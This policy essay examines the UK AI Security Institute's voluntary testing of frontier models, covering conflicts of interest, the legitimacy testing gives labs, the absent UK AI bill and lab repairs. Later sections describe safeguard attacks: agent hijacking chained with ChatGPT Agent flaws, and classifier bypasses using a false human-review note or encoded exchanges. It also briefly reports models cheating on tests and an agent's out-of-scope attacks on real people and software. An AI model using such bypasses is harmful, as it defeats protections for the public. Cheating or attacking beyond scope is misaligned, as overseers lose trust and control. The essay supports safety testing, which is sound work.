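Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which former employees may be unable to sell for years while the company is private. If an evaluator still holds £500,000 of shares in a lab and expects a critical report to reduce their value by 1%, the evaluator would expect to lose £5,000 by publishing it. For most AISI reports, the expected effect on share value would be close to zero, but a finding that threatened a launch or a stock-market listing could have a much larger effect.

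Financial interests can also bias an evaluator against the company being tested. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic may gain if OpenAI's model looks dangerous. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic kept its stake or has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake, but its ban on financial control covers only the company being evaluated, not its competitors.

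OpenAI once had a more direct hold over its former staff through their shares. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares. A former employee bound by such an agreement could hardly have published a frank assessment of OpenAI's next model. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

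Shares are the easiest tie between evaluators and labs to remove, since their owner can usually sell them once there is a buyer. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, is a technology investor whose holdings had included Anthropic. When he took charge of AISI's predecessor in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building models like Anthropic's. If Anthropic goes public, AISI could reasonably ask recruits from the company to sell their shares.

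### Shared beliefs about risk

An evaluator with no shares and no plans to leave may still see AI much as the labs do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, 2026), as quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and frontier company employees. It says the two groups often move in the same professional and social circles and belong to "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI. Bogen and her co-authors fear that this could produce an ideological "monoculture" in which nobody questions the evaluators' methods or findings hard enough. Kalkar and colleagues give no count of these ties, so the claim is best read as informed observation.

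Shared beliefs can shape an evaluation before any testing starts. If everyone planning it thinks the main danger is an AI-assisted pandemic, nobody may suggest checking whether the same model gives people bad advice about welfare benefits. Kalkar and colleagues connect this narrowness to the labs' priorities. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who accepts that threshold can report honestly on catastrophic risks while ignoring the harms most users are likely to face.

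But a view common at the labs can still be correct. Intelligence agencies also worry about cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and ministers chose AISI's focus on security. Shared beliefs become a problem when they keep out people who would ask different questions. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include specialists in the settings where people use AI, and disabled users where accessibility is at stake. Such a team would probably have more varied blind spots than one drawn from three labs, whatever its members thought about extinction.

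### Friendships and professional circles

Friendship is more likely to affect how an evaluator treats a particular lab. The field is small enough for its leading figures to have worked together for years. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, published "AI safety via debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue with each other in front of a human judge. Irving became AISI's chief scientist, Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Co-authors are not necessarily friends, and these three may disagree about a lot, but probably few inspectors in other industries have written papers with the head of a company they inspect.

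Kwak describes cultural capture, in which officials lean towards people they regard as their own group. An evaluator influenced in this way might accept a former colleague's explanation a little too quickly, or ring them before writing something harsh. These small favours would be hard to detect, and they are sometimes good practice. A phone call can prevent a mistake, and an evaluator who knows the lab's staff may get a straight answer in an hour when a stranger would wait a week.

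*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps such connections among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser before working at a Georgetown research centre and at a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the bodies that checked oil companies, and if staff moved freely between them. He also applies METR's own conflict-of-interest test to the group by asking whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if the full details were published.

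Much of his case concerns money and doesn't apply to AISI, which taxpayers fund. The column in Mint argues that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest and that its London base keeps it away from Silicon Valley's financial and ideological bubble. The first point is fair for the institution, although individual staff may still own shares. The second is less convincing, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so AISI's researchers can easily meet lab employees at seminars and parties.

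### The case for hiring insiders

Few people outside the labs have trained a frontier model or built its safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues worry about evaluators' independence but accept that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with lab staff. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026) conclude that excluding everyone with past connections to a lab would probably be "both impractical and undesirable". If AISI recruited only academics and civil servants, it would depend more on the labs to explain its own results.

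Former lab staff also know where to look for problems. Someone who built a lab's classifiers can guess which attacks they will miss. Someone who helped write a launch document knows which awkward results tend to end up in an appendix and which internal records to ask for. This knowledge goes out of date within a year or two, so the recruits most useful for testing a lab's current model are often those who left the lab most recently, which complicates conflict-of-interest rules.

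Some people leave labs out of distrust. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had left in February. His resignation letter suggested that the company found it hard to let its values govern its decisions. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

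These departures show that having worked at a lab is a poor guide to how someone feels about it. They are weaker evidence about AISI, since none of the three is known to have joined a government tester. Their reasons for leaving also differ. Hitzig feared that advertising would lead OpenAI to manipulate its users, and a tester concerned mainly with bioweapons might not look into that.

### Bias towards alarm

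Other critics make the opposite complaint, that people with these backgrounds exaggerate the danger. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were in revolt over Christiano's expected appointment. They thought his links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI catastrophe, could compromise the agency's objectivity. Christiano had publicly put the chance of disaster from advanced AI quite high. Hogarth had called in a 2023 Financial Times essay for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down. Bak-Coleman, who also thinks evaluators are too close to industry, dismisses predictions of human extinction as "crank claims".

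His two complaints are compatible. A researcher who believes AI could kill everyone may also believe a particular lab is more responsible than its competitors. That researcher could overstate what the lab's model can do and still be forgiving about how the lab behaves.

Alarm about AI may also help testers' careers. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), used the published CVs of American bank regulators to show that people moved both into and out of regulation more often when enforcement was intense. Lucca and his colleagues thought this fitted badly with the idea that regulators do favours for future employers. They thought it fitted better with what they called "regulatory schooling", in which officials gain from complicated rules because their expertise becomes more valuable. By the same logic, a specialist in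 testing for catastrophic risk gains when governments and companies fear catastrophe and want more tests.

Exaggeration is easier to catch than leniency. If AISI overstated how well a model could attack a network, the lab would have the skill, the data and often the motive to correct it. Outsiders can also repeat some of AISI's tests because it has released its testing software, Inspect, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri note is already used by other national institutes and independent evaluators. When a report is too lenient, the lab has no reason to object, and the people who would object do not have the model. A bias towards alarm may therefore do more damage through AISI's choice of what to test than through its results, because if AISI never tests for everyday harms, there is no result for anyone to correct.

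### Conflict-of-interest rules

AISI's staff are civil servants and CAISI's are federal employees, so both come under government rules that long predate AI testing. The American rules are more specific and carry criminal penalties.

| Tie to a lab | British civil servants | US federal employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recent job there | Must declare a conflict; managers decide what work is suitable | Must normally stay out of matters involving the former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them |
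| Shares | Must declare holdings that their post could affect; the department can order a sale | Commit a crime if they take part in matters affecting their shares, with limited exemptions |
| Talks about a job | Should report offers that could create a conflict | Face the same criminal ban as for shares |
| A job there after leaving | Senior staff need approval for up to two years; junior staff need it in certain cases, such as official dealings with the new employer | May usually join the lab, but may not represent it to the government on specific matters they worked on |

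In Britain, the department can make a departing official wait before taking a new job or forbid them to lobby for a time, but the rules carry no legal penalty. The committee that then vetted such appointments let Sunak take the posts at Anthropic and Microsoft on condition that he did not lobby the government for either company. The American ban on representation would similarly let a CAISI scientist test a lab's model in June and help build its successor in September, provided that someone else dealt with the government.

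The American rules on job talks are much stricter than AEF-1. A federal tester negotiating for a job at Anthropic could not legally keep assessing the company without a waiver. AEF-1's question about simultaneous work also leaves out past employment. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors to disclose relevant interests from the previous 48 months.

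None of these rules covers beliefs or most friendships. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and call for more research. In the meantime, they borrow an idea from forensic science, where laboratories test examiners' skill by slipping simulated cases into their routine work. AISI could adapt this to test for favouritism. It could give two groups of staff the same transcript of a model misbehaving, tell one group that the model was Anthropic's and the other that it was a Chinese developer's, and compare how severely they graded it. This would be cheap and would reveal more about bias than asking staff to declare their friendships on a form.

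### The price of recusal and waiting periods

Recusing staff from work that involves a conflict of interest reduces a large institute's testing capacity fairly little. Suppose that 30 of AISI's 100 technical staff came from three labs, ten from each, and that each person had to stay away from their former employer's models for a year. Even if all 30 had just arrived, AISI would still have 90 people to test any one lab's model. Recusing specialists would be harder, since the institute may have only two people who can judge a particular biological test, and both may have come from the same lab. CAISI, with around a dozen staff, would face this problem much sooner.

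AISI could retain some of the recused specialists' expertise by letting them advise on methods while colleagues grade the results and write the report. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology do something similar for their medical guidelines. Experts with relevant ties to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Rotating evaluators between labs would weaken their friendships with lab staff, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that rotation reduces continuity, because each newcomer has to learn a lab's systems from scratch.

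A waiting period before staff can join a lab would be more expensive for them. A researcher who earns £100,000 at AISI and has an offer of £250,000 would lose £125,000 during an unpaid wait of six months. If AISI kept paying their salary, they would still lose £75,000, and the institute would pay £50,000 for no work. For ten leavers a year, it would pay £500,000, less than 1% of its £66 million budget.

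The greater harm would be to recruitment. A 28-year-old engineer who has already accepted a pay cut may turn down AISI if the job also delays the next one, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the institute's most critical asset. AISI could deter fewer candidates by applying the wait only to people who had led a test of the hiring lab, or edited a report on it, within the previous year. An engineer who maintained testing software could then leave for OpenAI the next day, while the person who decided how to describe GPT-6 Astra's behaviour would have to wait.

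## Legitimacy that testing gives the labs

An institute's tests might make the labs look safer than they are, even if it hires nobody from the labs, publishes everything it finds and softens nothing. This criticism of voluntary testers doesn't assume misconduct by anyone. For example, AISI could run a careful test, the lab could truthfully announce that AISI tested its model, and a customer or minister could then conclude that the model must be safe.

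### What labs can claim after a test

Charnock and colleagues observe that labs increasingly use the results of outside tests to show governments and others that their models are safe enough to release. The results often appear in a system card, the report that a lab publishes with a new model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, these reports can give little detail about how evaluators reached their results. Sometimes a lab gives no results. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that AISI had tested the model before release and shared the results with the American institute, but it did not say what AISI had found.

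The institutes claim much less for their tests. AISI says it has no role in certifying models as safe. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*) and does not present itself as an inspector.

A lab's announcement and an institute's disclaimer can both be accurate, but a customer may read only the announcement. Hatheway contrasts AI with medicines, which American companies must test in clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. A drug company that advertises the agency's approval is reporting a decision that could have gone the other way, whereas AISI does not make approval decisions.

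Most results can help a lab's reputation. If AISI finds nothing serious, the lab can cite a clean test. If AISI finds a flaw and the lab fixes it, the lab can present the repair as proof that cooperation works, as OpenAI did with the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. An alarming finding about a model's hacking ability also publicizes how capable the model is. But a lab does not gain credit from every result. OpenAI gained little from AISI's September report on Astra's misconduct, and it would gain even less from a published flaw that it had refused to fix.

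Ministers also gain credit from testing. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office answered that AISI had just tested Astra. This was true and relevant, but the public learned only that a test had happened. Araujo and colleagues write that the institutes have "state-backed legitimacy", which they see as useful for bringing countries together on AI safety. A lab that mentions AISI in a launch announcement gains some of that legitimacy, and a minister who has praised AISI's access to the labs has little reason to object.

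### How much to infer from silence

A lab may deserve some of the credit it gains from government testing. If AISI tests a model thoroughly, would publish any serious flaw, and reports none, that is evidence that the model is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on what AISI does with its findings.

Suppose AISI tests 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious flaw. Its tests identify 140 of the flawed models (70%), miss the other 60, and raise no false alarms. These figures are invented.

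| What happens to the 140 findings | Models with no public warning | Flawed models among them | Chance that a model with no warning is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI publishes all of them | 860 | 60 | 7% |
| AISI publishes half, and labs leave the other flaws unfixed | 930 | 130 | 14% |
| AISI publishes none, and labs fix nothing | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| AISI publishes half, and labs repair the other flaws | 930 | 60 | 6.5% |
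| AISI publishes none, and labs repair every flaw found | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

A reader who assumes that AISI publishes everything will put the risk at 7%. If AISI publishes only half of its findings and the labs ignore the rest, the true risk is 14%, and the labs get credit for models twice as dangerous as the reader thinks. If AISI publishes nothing and the labs fix nothing, a tested model is as risky as an untested one. This holds even if AISI has good reasons not to publish, such as keeping attack methods secret.

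The result depends on how many flaws the labs repair. If they fix every flaw that AISI reports privately, the risk falls slightly below 7%, because the repairs increase the number of sound models. If they fix only half of the 70 unpublished flaws, the risk is about 10%. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5 before launch show that private reports can lead to fixes.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the labs repair all of the unpublished flaws or none of them, because the public sees the same 70 warnings and 930 models without warnings in either case. Silent repair also makes a lab that had to fix ten serious flaws look no worse than one that had none. AISI could correct much of this by publishing how many serious flaws it had reported privately and how many the labs had fixed, without describing any of them.

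For other numbers, let f be the share of models with a flaw, d the share of flaws that testing finds, w the share of findings that AISI withholds, and r the share of withheld flaws that labs repair. The chance that a model with no public warning is flawed is

f × (1 − d + d × w × (1 − r)) ÷ (1 − f × d × (1 − w))

Short tests do as much damage here as secrecy. If a rushed test finds only 30% of flaws instead of 70%, the risk in a model without a warning is about 15%, even when AISI publishes everything. Private evaluators have had this problem with Astra. NPR reports that SecureBio disclosed it got four business days with the model, though OpenAI had agreed to five. The evaluators' own standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI could truthfully claim that SecureBio had tested Astra, and a reader would have to look up SecureBio's disclosure to learn how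 little time it had.

Even a long test whose results are published in full covers only the situations the testers tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much about a model outside the specific settings of a test. The example also understates how common some flaws are. By the end of 2025, AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so the share of models with that flaw was closer to 100% than to the example's 20%. Silence about a particular tested model's safeguards therefore never meant that they had held.

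### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

The political argument is that voluntary testing displaces law. Ministers who can point to AISI may feel less need to legislate, and voters who have heard that a government institute tests the models may not press for a law. Britain is the best place to look for this effect, because its governments have discussed a law on frontier AI for about as long as AISI has existed.

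In August 2023 a House of Commons committee urged the government to include a "tightly focused" AI law in the legislative plans it would set out in the King's Speech that November. The committee warned that, with an election coming, Britain might otherwise have no such law before the end of 2025, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. On 16 November, two weeks after launching AISI, the government replied that it would not immediately introduce AI-specific legislation, according to Bristows' *AI governance update*.

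The government was reluctant to legislate before AISI existed, although the timing makes testing look like a substitute for law. It set out its light-touch approach in a white paper in March 2023, the month before it announced the taskforce that became AISI. So AISI cannot have caused the original decision, though it may have made that decision easier to keep.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but no bill followed. Peers complained about the broken promise, and the government had still made no progress under Andy Burnham in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In a Lords debate that June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach".

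In an August interview with Reuters, the minister Kanishka Narayan praised Britain's access to unreleased models. This is the closest a minister has come to defending the voluntary approach by pointing to AISI. ITPro reported that he was open to regulation but said he cared more about safety than about "obsessing only with the mechanism". On this view, a law can wait while the voluntary system works, and AISI's access is the main sign that it works.

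That system failed for several weeks in the autumn, when the White House interrupted AISI's access. In a speech after access returned, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had announced "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. If successful testing had been the main thing holding back a bill, one would expect its failure to bring the bill closer, but a few weeks is a short time to change a policy, and the quick return of access removed much of the pressure to do so.

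Better evidence comes from the harms that AISI does not test for. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It had taken evidence on sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. AISI's tests for cyber-attacks and biological weapons could do little to reassure anyone about these harms, yet Britain has no dedicated AI law for them either. The government's reluctance to legislate therefore extends well beyond the risks for which AISI's testing could provide an excuse.

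The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* identifies a gap where AISI might have a role, because regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a dangerous one from coming out. The government missed its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. It replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports, so ministers could have given the same answer if AISI had never existed.

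Ten days later Burnham gave another reason to wait. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that he wanted countries to agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws of its own. He hoped to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, but conceded that governments might have to introduce some safeguards sooner. The Commons business committee had already rejected this order, insisting that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

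### Investment and pressure from Washington

Ministers have been open about the economic reason for regulating lightly. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that they want Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment and argue that regulating AI by how people use it leaves room for innovation. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, an August 2026 editorial, attributes the lack of an AI bill to fear that new rules would stifle the technology's momentum. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told MPs and peers in November 2025 that the government's outlook was "very optimistic and commercial-focused", Computer Weekly reported.

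American pressure probably explains some of the delay since 2025. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had put off the bill to align with the new Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers could have had either motive without believing that AISI had made frontier models safe.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China that lie outside Britain's legal reach. A government could reasonably doubt how much a British law would achieve alone, but the committee still wanted one.

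The economic explanation has the most support. It fits the government's reluctance both before AISI existed and over harms that AISI ignores, and ministers say they want the investment. AISI probably helps them defend a choice they had already made for other reasons. This effect is smaller than displacement but could still matter, because a minister with no institute to mention would find it harder to tell MPs that the government was dealing with the most dangerous models.

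Voluntary access could also delay a law without reassuring anyone. If ministers thought there was a one-in-five chance that introducing a bill would lead the White House or the labs to cut AISI off, they might hold back the bill to keep the access, even if they thought the tests were inadequate. There is no public evidence that ministers have reasoned this way, though they clearly value the access.

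### The White House accord

In the United States, labs and the government have openly offered voluntary checks as a reason for public trust. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The one-page document commits each company to four things, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*:

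- internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. It also names no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply after very different tests.

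One stated purpose of the accord is to give customers and the public greater confidence in advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the next day that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the labs' technology would work as intended, though none of the new audits had yet produced findings. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a sympathetic account in a conservative outlet, describes the accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

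All this shows that labs seek credit for voluntary checks and can receive it before the checks take place. It is weaker evidence that such checks prevent legislation. Earlier in September Trump had already posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as reported in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He was not about to propose a law that the accord then made unnecessary. The accord might still discourage Congress from legislating, although it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

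At least one signatory has kept asking for legislation. In a November essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed principles for a law that would include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that labs submit to testing to avoid legislation. A sceptic might recall Richard Olney's advice to the railroads and suspect that Anthropic wants a law it finds acceptable, but a company that wanted no law at all would be unlikely to propose what one should contain.

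If AISI or CAISI were abolished to stop the labs from benefiting from the institutes' reputations, the labs could cite private auditors instead. The accord lets a company choose and pay its own auditor, whereas taxpayers fund AISI, which has published several findings that labs probably didn't welcome. Closing the public institutes might therefore give the public less information without much reducing the labs' credibility.

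### Findings that strengthen the case for a law

Defenders of voluntary testing think it brings legislation closer, because a government cannot make a good case for regulating dangers it has never seen. Some of AISI's work has been used in this way. GlobalCapital's editorial used the institute's August report about agents attacking real people and software to argue that Britain's approach looked "untenable". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) lists AISI's research on models that cheat in tests among the developments behind calls for labs to slow down.

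The business committee went further in November. It praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but also called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator to enforce it. Under its proposal, AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks to accept, and the regulator would act on them. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a lab disagree about whether a model is safe. These MPs, at least, still wanted legislation after learning about AISI's work.

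AISI's largest known effect on a politician came the same month. It wrote to Burnham that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. He asked AISI to publish the letter and repeated its warning to the Liaison Committee. The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who credits the change to the letter and to a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

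Those two causes are hard to separate. The attack had forced the department to take services offline the week before, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. A prime minister whose benefits department had been disrupted might have taken up the subject without the letter. But the letter gave him a specific worry about AI systems that build better AI systems, which he could not have got from the attack alone.

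AISI's warning got the prime minister's attention. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and put AI safety at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, as 10 Downing Street announced. But he set no date for a bill, and he offered the labs more voluntary testing.

The next parliamentary session will better test the critics' claim that voluntary testing prevents legislation. If ministers introduce a frontier AI bill and use AISI's findings to justify it, voluntary testing will have helped to produce a law. If they decline again and cite AISI's access to the labs as the reason, the critics will have the direct evidence they now lack.

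## Influence gained through voluntary access

Defenders of voluntary testing can accept much of the criticism and still want AISI to continue. Their case rests on Britain's weak position. Foreign-owned companies build most of the strongest models, and a British law would take years to pass and could not override the US government. Defenders argue that if AISI turned down the access labs offer, it would see no new models before release, and nobody would benefit.

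### Access without waiting for a law

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street in May 2023 and agreed to give British experts early access to their models, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian retelling of a TIME magazine profile. AISI opened six months later. The science department, DSIT (2026), reported in its annual accounts that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Britain still has no frontier AI law, so if ministers had insisted on passing one first, AISI would have had no pre-release access in its first three years.

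Voluntary testing has also given the government people who know how to test a frontier model. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented recruits. He did not mention legal powers. A regulator with legal powers but no experienced testers could demand access to a model but might have to ask the lab what to look for. Voluntary testing could therefore help the government prepare for compulsory testing, even if defenders of the voluntary approach are in no hurry to make that change.

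Ministers usually defend the arrangement by its results. When AISI published its trends report in December 2025, Computer Weekly quoted Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, describing the British approach as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". AISI's leaders emphasise relationships. In a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Henry de Zoete, the director, credited these relationships for the institute's access to the most important models.

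The premise that Britain must choose between testing by consent and not testing at all is mostly implicit. Neither man has claimed it, and some of AISI's warmest supporters reject it. The Bloomberg columnist whose article appeared in Mint wants labs to invite AISI in as an evaluator, but she also asks what the point is of monitoring a dangerous technology "if you can't stop it from being built".

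### Repairs after government tests

In early 2025, according to ПульсХаб, AISI rarely disclosed whether companies had acted on its findings. The most detailed evidence that companies do act on them came on 12 September that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found two flaws in it after launch. Its testers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. They then got an attack to work by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text that takes over an AI agent's behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but the finding had no bearing on the decision to launch.

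From May 2025, AISI's testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. They met OpenAI's engineers about once a week. AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of them about configuration errors that let harmful material in or out of the products without triggering moderation. OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers and used AISI's jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

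CEPA's claim that OpenAI fixed all of these flaws before releasing GPT-5 in August goes further than OpenAI's own account. OpenAI wrote only that it had "triaged" (sorted and assessed) the reports and that some had led to fixes of several kinds. The work continued through both products' releases.

Anthropic made a larger change after both institutes attacked its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen Claude's conversations. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the attacks. One got material past the classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched that flaw. Another encoded a harmful exchange so that the usual detection methods missed it, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Such a redesign can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, so it is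 probably more useful than several patches.

Both accounts come from the companies whose products had the flaws. AISI published only a short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and referred readers to the labs for the findings. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did the same two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Press coverage, such as CyberScoop's, relied on what the companies had disclosed. The institutes' endorsement is some evidence that the accounts are accurate, since they could have objected to a false one. But a lab that fixed some flaws and ignored others would have reason to write only about those it fixed.

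The government's claims are broader and less detailed. In a March 2026 written answer recorded in Hansard, Narayan said that labs had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release, but gave no figure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified "dozens" of vulnerabilities, citing the science department's annual report. The performance section of that report counts models tested, staff and access agreements, but not vulnerabilities. In its factsheet on AISI's trends report, the UK government claims that testing also helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". An example of such a decision would make this claim easier to assess.

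AISI's best measurement of progress is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they had needed for another released six months earlier. AISI did the testing itself and had no obvious reason to make the labs' products look good. But the result doesn't show how much of the improvement AISI caused, because labs were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons.

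| Reported change | Who reports it | Effect on a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent found by CAISI | The lab (OpenAI) | None reported; the product was already out |
| OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards after attacks by AISI | The lab, which also summarised AISI's view | Safeguards changed around two launches; no delay reported |
| Anthropic patched and restructured its classifiers after attacks by both institutes | The lab (Anthropic) | Testing began before launch and continued after it; no delay reported |
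| Labs addressed "a large number" of flaws before release | A minister in the department that runs AISI | Safeguards changed before launch; no delay reported |
| A newer model took 40 times the effort to jailbreak | The tester (AISI) | None reported |

Two leading labs let government testers attack unfinished safeguards, admitted that the attacks had worked, and described what they had changed as a result. No third party has confirmed these changes, but they are still more than critics of voluntary testing sometimes acknowledge.

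### How much the repairs were worth

The number of flaws AISI reports overstates its contribution, because others might have found some of them. OpenAI put its products through more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, and Anthropic pays outsiders to find vulnerabilities through a bug bounty programme. AISI's testers also had help that an attacker would lack. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for ordinary malicious users to reach.

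In an invented example, AISI reports 12 flaws to a lab. The lab's other testers would soon have found eight of them, and attackers could never have exploited two of the remaining four without inside information. AISI has therefore kept two usable flaws from attackers. If either would have helped someone to culture a pathogen, the work was worth doing.

Defenders of voluntary access have less evidence that it affects whether or when a lab releases a model. None of the public accounts describes a lab postponing or cancelling a launch because of something AISI or CAISI found. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos before AISI published its evaluation, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had seen the model's out-of-scope attacks, though with safeguards switched on.

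A lab may have delayed an unannounced launch by a week to finish a repair, and outsiders would never have known. OpenAI also chose not to tie AISI's biological testing to any single launch. It argued that continuing work goes deeper than a one-off test, which is plausible because an attack that fails in May may succeed in July, once the testers understand how the safeguards fit together. But continuing work has no point at which AISI has finished and the lab must respond before launching.

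The record supports a modest defence of voluntary access. Government testers have influenced how labs protect their models, but there is no public evidence that they have influenced whether labs release them.

### What labs want from the institutes

A tester has less reason to fear offending labs if the labs also need the institutes. Statements from two labs give some support to the idea that they do. Anthropic wrote that governments bring knowledge of cyber-security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (the study of who might attack and how). OpenAI listed access to national-security expertise among the benefits of its partnerships. An evaluator judging whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous may need to know which obstacles have defeated real weapons programmes. Much of that knowledge is secret, and a company cannot get it by hiring experts.

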